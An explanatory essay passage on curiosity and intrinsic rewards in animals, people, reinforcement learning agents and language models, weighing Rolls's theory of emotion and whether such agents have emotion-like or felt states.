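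*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses the task reward and the intrinsic reward separately instead of adding them together. Exploratory policies start from a base policy and take several learning steps towards higher intrinsic reward. The program then adjusts the base policy so that these steps end where the task reward is high. In a simple example, the task reward is highest at position 0 and the intrinsic reward at −2. If each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, an exploratory policy that starts from a base policy at 1.125 reaches 0 after two steps.

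### Fear of the new

In animals, fear acts separately from curiosity and limits exploration. In 1955 Montgomery found that rats explored the enclosed alleys of a maze more than the raised, open ones, and argued that new places arouse both curiosity and fear. Researchers later based a standard test of anxiety on this conflict, in which rats given drugs such as diazepam spend more time in the open. The drug seems to reduce the fear that had been holding back their curiosity.

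Wild rats may avoid a familiar feeding place for days if someone puts a new object there. They also tend to eat only a little of an unfamiliar food, and they avoid it afterwards if they fall ill. Eating a small amount limits the harm if the food is poisonous, so fear can make exploration safer without stopping it. An agent with a fixed β and no penalty for danger has no incentive to begin with a small sample.

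The balance also changes with age. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik (2022) gave people a task in which avoiding losses could prevent them from discovering the true rule. Young children explored more than adults and understood the rule better, although they too expected exploring to lead to losses. Adults learned as well as children when shown the kind of evidence children gathered, so they had understood the rule less well because of what they tried, not because they were less able to learn.

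Exploring more in childhood could be useful for two reasons. A child has more years than an adult to use what she learns, much as an untried option is worth more with ten choices left than with one. Other people also feed and protect her, so a failed experiment does less harm. Exploration may not decline steadily with age, however, since Linda Spear's 2000 review of adolescence describes a rise in novelty seeking at that age in both rodents and people.

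### Electric shocks for an answer

Curiosity can also outweigh the desire to avoid an unpleasant outcome. In 2016 Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left joke pens on a table while 54 students waited for what they thought was the real experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten yellow pens and knew only that some had batteries. Students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while those with labelled pens clicked about one green and two red. The shocks were about 60 volts, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016).

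In a second study, students had ten pens of each colour and again clicked the yellow ones most. A third study, which had 53 participants according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*, replaced the shocks with sounds. Each participant had 48 buttons that played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. Students clicked about 39 buttons when most of the labels were question marks and about 28 when most named the sound, and those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In an online study with pictures of insects, people uncovered fewer pictures if they first had to predict how they would feel.

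The pen experiment is good evidence that uncertainty makes people click, but weaker evidence that it makes them accept more pain. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks would have given about two and a half shocks, compared with two from the red pens. The students with labelled pens also clicked more red pens than green, although they knew what would happen. Some may have been bored, or curious about how a shock feels. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* found something similar in people left alone with their thoughts and a device that gave four types of shock. Most tried all four and showed no clear preference for the unpredictable one. Many said they were curious, but some may have been testing how much they could endure.

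Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off more directly in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. Their 32 participants watched videos of magic tricks and rated how much they wanted to know the secret. After each video, a wheel of fortune showed the chance of losing a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six. Participants could always refuse the gamble, but if they accepted, winning might earn them the solution and losing might add to an electric shock at the end. On other trials the prize was food, and participants had not eaten for at least two hours.

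People accepted fewer gambles as the risk grew and more as their curiosity grew. In a statistical model of their choices, each additional unit of risk multiplied the odds of accepting by 0.46, and each additional unit of desire for the prize multiplied them by 2.11, so a unit of desire almost offset a unit of risk. The experiment found no reliable difference between wanting a secret and wanting food.

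To test whether curious people take risks because they misjudge the odds, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. The data favoured, by about 180 to 1, a model in which desire had no effect on the estimates, which suggests that these participants took the risk knowingly.

The researchers then scanned 61 people, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. This time, food affected choices more than curiosity did, perhaps because preparing for the scan had made people hungrier. For both prizes, activity in the ventral striatum was higher when people saw something they would later gamble for, and activity in the dorsal striatum was higher when they accepted the gamble. This fits the idea that the brain compares food and knowledge on a common scale, although a brain region can respond to both without encoding them as interchangeable.

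The stakes were low, since the researchers set the shock at a level that was uncomfortable but not painful. Nobody received one, though 89 per cent of those asked rated the likelihood of a shock at least 3 out of 5. Lau and colleagues also excluded two people from the scanning experiments for accepting every gamble, so the results leave out the participants least deterred by risk.

Information can be painful even when no shock is involved. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* gives the example of someone who has just bought a house and keeps looking up nearby house prices. This can easily cause regret, even though it's too late to change the purchase.

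### The dark room

An agent that seeks prediction error may end up in front of a noisy television, because it can't predict the static. If an agent instead avoids prediction error, it seems that it should find a dark, silent room, where it can predict everything, and stay there until it starves.

This is a problem for the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is again Shannon surprise, with the probability of each observation o taken from the creature's own model of the world. Critics asked how the principle could be true, since animals do leave dark rooms.

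Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects one. Evolution has given most animals a model in which they are usually warm, fed and surrounded by change. If a person's model gives a probability of one in four to an ordinary meal and one in a thousand to starving in the dark, the meal carries 2 bits of surprise and starving carries about 10. The person therefore leaves the room to reduce surprise, while an animal adapted to caves may stay.

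The reply works only if these expectations resist change from experience. An agent that updated its beliefs freely would hardly be surprised by darkness after 100 dark moments in a row. An animal has to keep expecting food through weeks of hunger. If an expectation persists despite the evidence and the animal acts to fulfil it, it is hard to tell apart from a goal. On this reading, Friston and his colleagues have put gene-specified goals into the model and called them expectations.

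Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that theories based on prediction alone can't explain motivation in a way that is both realistic and possible to compute. He thought the free-energy principle might avoid this problem, but only as a highly idealised model. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that appeals to built-in expectations can be stretched to fit almost any behaviour. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied that year that animals are optimists that predict good outcomes and act to bring them about. But people also predict bad outcomes. A student who expects to fail an exam doesn't usually try to fail it, so the theory still has to explain which predictions people act on.

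Newer versions of Friston's theory score a plan by what the agent expects to learn as well as by how well the outcome fits its preferences:

score = expected information gain + expected log₂ P(o)

Suppose staying in the dark teaches the agent nothing and leads to an outcome that has probability 1/8 under its preferences. The score is 0 − 3 = −3 bits. If going outside is expected to provide 1 bit of information and lead to outcomes with probability 1/4 under those preferences, the score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit, so the agent goes out. The formula has no separate weight β because both terms are in bits, but whoever sets the preferences still decides how much information is worth relative to outcomes such as a meal.

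*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* again makes the weight on curiosity explicit. Its simulated agent chooses between an option that never gives a reward and one that gives a reward half the time. An agent that badly wants the reward and has no curiosity prefers the second option. A curious agent that doesn't care about the reward also prefers it, because its outcome is uncertain. Their choices alone therefore can't show which goal each is pursuing. With a strongly negative weight on curiosity, the agent keeps repeating its first choice, which is a simple version of the dark-room problem.

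### Prices and limits

An agent that only tries to raise or lower a single quantity can get stuck in front of the television or in the dark room. Adding other goals can prevent this, but the agent then needs a rule for choosing between them. If it uses a weighted sum, enough novelty can outweigh any finite amount of danger. A condition like the one in EIPO instead sets a limit that no amount of novelty can override, at least if the agent correctly measures whether it is within that limit.

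EIPO's limit protects only what the designer included in the score. An agent that has collected every point it knows how to get loses no points by dancing with skulls, so EIPO would not stop it unless dying lowered its score. For a robot taking similar risks near a staircase, damage would need to count as a separate loss before the first fall. Pain and fear serve this purpose in animals, and hunger changes how much they give up by exploring from hour to hour, which a fixed β cannot capture. Participants in Lau and colleagues' experiment behaved as if they were weighing mild shocks against satisfying their curiosity. The experiment can't show whether people would weigh a serious injury in the same way or refuse to risk it at all.

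## Whether intrinsic rewards make agents emotion-like

The agent that jumped back and forth over a rolling skull looked as if danger fascinated it. Its designers had given it a reward for unfamiliar screens and nothing that they would have called an emotion. But Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, and his definition mentions neither neurons nor feelings, so it might cover the agent too. The argument goes like this:

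1. Emotions are states that instrumental reinforcers produce. (An instrumental reinforcer is something that an individual will learn an arbitrary action to get or avoid.)
2. In animals, finding something new is an instrumental reinforcer.
3. An intrinsic reward plays the same role in an artificial agent.
4. The agent therefore has states that are emotions by this definition.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. It also doesn't depend on curiosity: if the argument works for novelty, it works for a program that learns to press a button for points, since that program also has an instrumental reinforcer. Premise 2 still matters because it supplies an animal counterpart, so we can ask whether the agent's state resembles what people call curiosity or interest.

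### Whether the definition fits emotions

In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) names two kinds of exception that would count against his definition of emotion: an emotion caused by something neither rewarding nor punishing, and a reward or punisher that causes no emotion.

Prashanth Ak offered a candidate for the first kind in *Reward and punishment* (Times Higher Education, 2006), a review of an earlier book by Rolls. Ak thought the definition mostly worked well but could not see how it covered respect or grudging admiration. For example, a chess player may admire the move that beats her, even though she would have prevented it if she could.

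When the appraisal theorists Tobias Brosch and David Sander argued that emotions depend on a person's core values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, Rolls replied that values are themselves instrumental reinforcers and useful additions to his list. He could say the same about a chess player's love of good chess. Ak worried that such replies stretch the concepts of reward and punishment until they fit anything. If whatever matters to someone counts as a reinforcer, no emotion can be a counterexample, but the definition then gives little help in deciding which machines qualify.

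Ak also noticed that Rolls lists tannic acid as a punisher because it hinders protein absorption, although people enjoy the tannin in red wine, often with a steak. Similarly, Rolls lists novelty as a reward, but wild rats are wary of new objects.

The definition may also be too wide. *Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000) objects that reinforcement and causation are not enough to define emotion. For example, a ten-line program can choose between two buttons and keep a running average of the reward from each. It will learn to choose whichever button we reward, so the reward is an instrumental reinforcer. When a button stops giving rewards, its average falls, but few people would call that frustration.

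Appraisal theories have stricter criteria for emotion. In Klaus Scherer's version, as Rolls describes it, a person evaluates how relevant an event is, what it implies for their goals, how well they can cope with it, and what it means for their self-concept and social norms. Rolls regards the first part of appraisal as another name for deciding whether something is a reward or a punisher, and he considers his theory and appraisal theory mutually supportive. But the two theories have different implications for machines. The two-button program has a simple version of relevance, but nothing that corresponds to norms or a self-concept.

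Other theories tie emotion to the body, which would exclude most programs. William James thought that emotional feelings come from sensing bodily changes such as a racing heart. Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain constructs emotions partly from its representation of the body's internal state, which it constantly regulates. Rolls answers with evidence from patients whose autonomic nervous system had degenerated, so that their hearts and guts sent little emotional feedback to the brain. They performed normally on a gambling task used to study emotional decisions. People with spinal injuries also continued to report emotions, some stronger than before.

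This evidence counts against the idea that every emotion needs a signal from the body while it is happening. But the patients had spent most of their lives with such signals, so their cases can't show that a system that never had a body could have emotions.

Panksepp, who studied play in rats, wanted to start from feelings. He asks in the subtitle of *Integrating bottom-up internalist views of emotional feelings with top-down externalist views* whether changes in feeling might themselves be what rewards and punishes an animal. If they are, food strengthens an action because it feels good. A number that strengthens a program's action without any feeling would then be a reward only by analogy, and premise 3 would fail along with premise 1. Rolls replies that nobody knows how to test for subjective states in many animals, while anyone can test whether an animal will work for something. That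 is a good reason for a neuroscientist to use Rolls's definition, but a weaker reason to think it captures everything that emotions are.

### Whether curiosity comes before the reward

Premise 2 has fairly good support if it means only that animals will work for novelty. But the emotion involved may not be curiosity. Rolls separates motivation from emotion by timing. For Rolls, a child who wonders what is in a parcel is motivated, and her emotion is the delight or disappointment she feels when she opens it. He also says that the sight of something associated with reward can produce an emotion that motivates, so the closed parcel may already make her happy. Even so, his theory covers her reaction to the contents more fully than her curiosity about them.

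In *Reinforcement, emotion, and consciousness* (2000), Carroll Izard questioned how Rolls explains both the response to novelty and the activation of emotions. Izard was one of several psychologists who counted interest among the basic emotions. Paul Silvia made a detailed case for this in *Interest—The Curious Emotion* (2008), arguing that interest has typical facial and vocal expressions, the function of making people learn, and its own pattern of appraisals. People find something interesting if they judge that it is new or complex and that they will be able to understand it. In one of Silvia's experiments, a hint about the subject of an abstract poem made the poem seem easier to understand, though no newer, and people who received the hint found the poem more interesting.

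A novelty bonus corresponds only to Silvia's first appraisal. The second is closer to expected learning progress, and it would explain why people find static dull even if every frame is new. An agent that keeps watching random photographs therefore lacks one of the two appraisals that produce interest in people.

Interest also differs from pleasure. People can find a disturbing painting interesting without enjoying it. Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, so the painting still counts as a reward if they will make an effort to see it. But it is harder to say which emotion this reward produces, because someone who wanted to see the painting and has just seen it is not simply happy.

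Panksepp attributed searching itself to an emotional system he called SEEKING. It was one of his seven basic emotional systems, along with RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY, which he capitalized to distinguish them from the everyday words. SEEKING centres on a pathway of dopamine neurons from the midbrain to the ventral striatum. Electrical stimulation along this pathway makes a rat sniff and explore energetically even if there is nothing to find, and rats will press a lever to stimulate it themselves. Panksepp thought the system drives animals to look for food, mates and safety as well as new things. If so, curiosity would be one use of a general eagerness that is an emotion even before any reward arrives.

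Rolls rejects the idea that there are a few basic emotions. He argues that Panksepp relied on brain stimulation that sets off behaviours like fixed action patterns, such as flight, which need no emotional state between stimulus and response. This is a reasonable objection to treating a stimulated rat's sniffing as emotion, but it doesn't apply to rats pressing a lever to get the stimulation, because lever pressing is an arbitrary action and passes Rolls's own test for a reward.

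Drug studies also suggest that searching and enjoying depend on partly different mechanisms. According to Rolls's review, drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how much people say they want food or cocaine, but not how much they say they like them. Rolls thinks we normally want things because we like them, and that wanting and liking separate mainly when something interferes with the system, as in addiction. For novelty in particular, the monkey experiments on the zona incerta are another reason to doubt Panksepp's choice of circuit.

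### Carruthers's theory of curiosity

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a third account of what happens before the discovery. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* begins with two rival accounts. Many philosophers have taken curiosity to be a desire to know something, but that desire requires a concept of knowledge, and it is controversial whether even monkeys have one. Others have proposed, as Carruthers once did, that curiosity is an attitude towards a question, such as "what is around here?" This requires less of the creature, but a simple question is either answered or not, while a young rat's interest in a new maze fades gradually. It also seems unlikely that a bee has questions in mind when it flies around its hive before it starts to forage.

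Under the motoric theory, the question doesn't arise. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent. Groups of neurons compete, each predicting a different winner. One group prevails almost at once, and she pays no more attention. Then she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one. No prediction prevails quickly, and a separate signal of ignorance wins instead. That signal directly activates urges to look, approach or listen, and makes those actions seem attractive. What she learns is rewarding, and the urges weaken as her ignorance shrinks.

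In Carruthers's account, a curious person receives a signal that carries information about her ignorance, but she doesn't need to think of herself as ignorant. A program could therefore be curious in this sense without any self-knowledge. When a network learns to imitate a random network, its error is also a signal that something is unfamiliar.

In the chimpanzee, though, the signal comes first and triggers the investigation, while a novelty bonus arrives after the agent has reached the new screen and strengthens the actions that led there. To match the theory, an agent would need to detect that it doesn't know something and investigate for that reason. Because curiosity makes actions attractive, an animal can also weigh it against fear, as when someone wants to see what a bear will do and also wants to run.

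In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers calls curiosity an affective state, a class that includes moods, desires and pain as well as emotions. He says the theory does not depend on calling curiosity an emotion. The broader class may suit the argument about machines better, because we can ask whether an agent has a state that makes investigation attractive without first settling which affective states count as emotions.

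### When the reward is gone

Premise 3 has a more practical problem. Designers usually train an agent before using it. During training, the reward changes the settings of the agent's networks. Once training ends, designers can freeze those settings and stop calculating the bonus. The policy then chooses an action for each screen without receiving any reward. The agent may still head for unopened doors because it was trained to, but there is no reinforcer to produce a state.

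Novelty remains rewarding to an animal, so a goal can continue to control its exploration. Rolls includes this control in his definition of emotion, so he expects little emotion from habits. His test is devaluation, in which an experimenter makes the reward worthless outside the task, such as by feeding a monkey one food until it is full. A monkey acting for the goal stops reaching for that food at once, while one acting from habit does not.

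Researchers could run the same test on a program by setting the weight on novelty to zero. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* would behave as before, because their policy responds to screens and not to the current value of novelty. Further training would change their behaviour only gradually. By Rolls's test, such an agent acts from habit even while its designers are still training it. Rolls also places reinforcement learning in the habit system. He describes dopamine neurons as sending an error signal to the striatum, which slowly builds links between stimuli and responses.

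Reversing the rewards gives a similar result. Suppose a program values one picture at 1 and another at 0.2, and each unrewarded choice of the first picture lowers its value by a tenth of its current value. If the experimenter swaps the pictures' rewards, the program will make 16 unrewarded choices before it tries the second picture. According to Rolls, primates can switch after one unrewarded choice, because they have learned that when one picture stops being rewarded, the other starts. He takes this as evidence that their emotions depend on a model of the situation.

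Some agents pass the devaluation test. The foraging agent in the three corridors computed its plan from a learned model and the current reward. If Singh and colleagues had set the weight on neglected actions to zero, its next plan would have been to go back to waiting where it last found a worm. Rolls's definition therefore fits this agent, whose world has nine squares, better than it fits the program that beat the average human player at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject premise 1.

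### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models raise the same problem more sharply. Developers train a model to solve mathematics problems by having it write many answers and rewarding the correct ones. The model tends to settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. In 2025, several teams adapted exploration bonuses to prevent this.

One method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, comes from Runpeng Dai and colleagues. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The method gives a bonus for answers with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own text:

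perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the answer's n tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if each has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Suppose the bonus is a tenth of the natural logarithm of perplexity. A correct answer that earns 1 point then receives a total of 1.07 if its perplexity is 2 and 1.23 if it is 10, which encourages the model to keep producing unusual correct solutions. Among wrong answers, the confident ones receive the least. The method uses a second bonus, based on disagreement between several estimates of how well an answer will turn out. Dai and colleagues reported an improvement of about 3 points on a difficult mathematics competition.

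Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to the name. Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and they draw their standard from the tradition that he helped to start. They find four ingredients in it:

1. The agent has a component that learns to predict its environment.
2. That component improves through the agent's current interaction with the environment.
3. The agent's intrinsic reward comes from this improvement.
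4. The agent chooses its actions with that reward in view.

A fifth applies to open-ended inquiry, where the agent also has to decide what to predict. For language models, they add that the improvement must outlast the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

The perplexity bonus lacks the first ingredient, because it measures how unusual the model's own text is, not how well the model predicts anything outside it. A model could earn the bonus by phrasing a familiar proof oddly. The method may well make the model better at mathematics, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied answers are useful. But they object that trying varied answers is sampling, which an agent can do without finding out anything about the world.

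Two agents investigating a new material illustrate the difference. One thinks up varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them.

A few language-model systems come closer to the second agent. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary sentences, revises them as it acts, and seeks out events that they predict badly, all without changing the language model's settings. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards large changes in belief. Amayuelas and colleagues regard neither system as fully open-ended, because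 people supply the datasets or define what the hypotheses can be about.

An ordinary language model arguably already learns as it works, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can supply the first two ingredients, but say that it doesn't make the model choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. They mention a 2026 experiment in which Eric Elmoznino and colleagues trained a policy to choose the actions that most improved a frozen model's predictions. This worked only when the actions did not change the environment.

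The demand for lasting memory seems too strong as a condition for curiosity itself, since a person with severe amnesia can be curious about a parcel on the doorstep and forget it by evening. The demand makes more sense as advice for building a useful scientific assistant.

Their tests are more helpful than the dispute over the word. In one, which closely resembles Rolls's devaluation test, an agent chooses between actions that are about equally good for its task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the researcher removes the intrinsic signal. A language model trained with a perplexity bonus and then released would fail this test, because it no longer has an intrinsic signal to remove. The language-model agents on the simulated islands had no intrinsic reward to remove either.

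### Emotions as signals in a learning program

Other researchers have looked for emotions in the calculations of reinforcement learning. In *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015), Joost Broekens, Elmer Jacobs and Catholijn Jonker link each emotion to a quantity that a learner already uses. Hope and fear correspond to the value of the present state, with hope for a positive value and fear for a negative one. Joy and distress come from the error in the agent's prediction of value, which in its simplest form is

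δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the return that the agent expected, r the reward it receives, and V(s′) the return it expects from the next state. Suppose an agent stands at a closed door and expects novelty rewards worth 5. With γ = 0.99, if the door opens onto a new screen worth 1 and a room that promises another 8, then δ is 1 + 7.92 − 5 = 3.92, which the model labels joy. If it opens onto a familiar corridor worth only 2, δ is 1.98 − 5 = −3.02, which the model labels distress.

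Broekens and colleagues' simulated agents resembled emotional animals in some ways. The signal labelled joy weakened when a reward was repeated, and the signal labelled fear faded after a place stopped being harmful. These patterns follow fairly directly from the equations, since prediction errors shrink as predictions improve. The labels are therefore consistent with some familiar facts about emotion, but the simulations are weak evidence that they are correct.

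Experiments with people provide better evidence for the link. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues repeatedly asked 26 people how happy they were while they gambled for small sums, and later collected answers from more than 18,000 people who played a similar game on their phones. Happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether they had recently done better than they expected. Prediction errors therefore seem to affect how people feel, but this doesn't mean that anything with prediction errors has feelings.

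Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva (2015) searched for the reward function that would make an agent most successful, by evolving small programs that gave the agent extra signals. The signals that helped most resembled appraisals that psychologists had already proposed as causes of emotion. The resemblance is more interesting because the search selected signals only for how well the agents did. However, the researchers had chosen what the programs could be built from, and they judged the resemblance afterwards.

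These models are also hard to reconcile with Rolls's theory. They locate joy in the prediction error, the kind of signal that he says trains habits. He locates emotion in a representation of value that can change at once when a goal loses its worth. Someone looking for emotions in a reinforcement learner would therefore examine different parts of the program depending on which theory they followed.

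### A checklist for one agent

A single definition may be too blunt for this question, so we can also compare an agent with several typical features of emotion, some from Rolls's list of what emotions do. Random network distillation is a good case because Burda and colleagues described their agent fully. The table considers that agent during training, when it still receives a reward for novelty.

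| Feature | In people and other animals | In the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Emotions are usually pleasant or unpleasant | The bonus is never negative, but an outcome can be less novel than the agent predicted |
| Persistence | An emotion can last for minutes or longer after the event | The program calculates the bonus afresh for each screen |
| Satiation | Interest fades with exposure and recovers after deprivation | The bonus fades with exposure and barely recovers |
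| Attention and memory | Emotions affect what people notice, store and recall | Unexpected rewards change the policy more, but nothing redirects the agent's attention |
| Competition | Hunger and fear change how much curiosity counts | The program adds novelty and points with fixed weights |

The novelty bonus can't fall below zero, so neither can the true value of any state, measured in novelty rewards. These values therefore cover only the positive half of valence. In Broekens and colleagues' terms, the agent could feel joy, distress and hope about novelty, but not fear. This fits how it played with the skulls.

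The agent does worst on persistence. Rolls suggests that emotions outlast the events that trigger them so that an animal keeps pursuing its goal. The agent's value estimate can stay high while it crosses a room towards a door, which is a kind of persistence, but this estimate is a forecast that changes as soon as the screen does. The agent has no state like excitement that lasts after a discovery or raises its estimate of the next room's value, as a good mood might.

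Satiation is a closer match, since a familiar screen gives the agent less reward, just as a familiar sight interests a monkey less. But deprivation also made Butler's monkeys more eager to look, and the agent shows this effect only weakly. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running measure of how much the agent's novelty rewards vary, so a long dull period slightly increases the bonus for the next new screen.

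Intrinsic rewards don't come close to affecting the agent's attention and memory the way curiosity affects a person's. In 2014 Matthias Gruber and colleagues showed people an unrelated face while they waited for the answer to a trivia question. The more curious they were about the answer, the better they later remembered the face. A large unexpected reward can also strengthen irrelevant actions that the agent took beforehand, but this is a side effect of how the agent learns from rewards and leaves it with no memory of a particular event.

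*Commentary on Edmund Rolls* (Solms, 2019) endorses Rolls's point that the brain has many independent kinds of reinforcement, which it can't reduce to a common currency. Rolls thinks the brain must put rewards on a common scale to choose between them, but a thirsty animal still wants water in particular. Many curiosity-driven programs add all their rewards into one number at the start, so their value estimates don't distinguish expected points from expected novelty. Random network distillation has separate value functions for the two, which give it something like two specific goals, but novelty never becomes more important because the agent has been bored or less important because it is in danger.

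On this checklist, the agent has partial counterparts of valence, satiation and competition, but little else. Designers could add most of what is missing. For example, a running average of recent prediction errors would give the agent a simple mood, and a second signal could penalize damage. If a few extra lines of code could complete the checklist, many people would conclude that it describes what emotions do but can't be used to determine whether an agent has them.

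### Whether anything feels curious

Rolls would partly agree, because he separates emotional states, which may or may not be conscious, from conscious feelings. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex can sometimes identify the expression on a face they say they have not seen, and can react to it. In experiments that cut short the processing of a picture, neurons in a monkey's visual cortex responded for about 30 milliseconds under conditions in which people don't report seeing the picture but can still guess what it shows far better than chance. Under conditions in which people do see the picture, the neurons responded for 50 milliseconds or more. Since a brain can process emotional stimuli without awareness, a program with states that meet Rolls's definition need not feel anything.

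Rolls explains feeling quite differently from emotion. Humans, and perhaps some other animals, can make plans with several steps, such as "if she does this, then he will do that". When such a plan fails, the planner has to think about its earlier thoughts to find the step that was wrong. Rolls proposes that it feels like something to be a system that does this, and that emotions become conscious when they enter into this process. He supports this idea with evidence that the human orbitofrontal cortex, where he locates reward value, has connections to language areas, and that damage to it reduces the emotions people say they feel.

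He calls this a hypothesis and says it should not have practical implications. Even if he is right about which brain activity accompanies feeling, a critic can ask why correcting a plan should feel like anything. Panksepp would also object, because he believed that animals have feelings that do not depend on higher-order thought.

Rolls's two accounts apply to different kinds of machine. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* receives a reward for novelty during training but never examines a plan for mistakes. A language model can write out a plan, find a faulty step and correct it, which at least resembles the activity that Rolls links to consciousness. But any curiosity bonus it received ended before anyone used it, and it has no current reward that could enter into this reasoning. A language model's statement that it is curious is poor evidence of a feeling, because it learned to write from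 people who said such things about themselves.

WorldLLM already combines a language model with an intrinsic reward that guides its actions as it works, and a later version might also reason about why it learned nothing from its last experiment. Rolls would then have to say whether his hypothesis applies to that system. He suggests fully working out which brain systems produce the feelings that people report, and then looking for similar computations in others.
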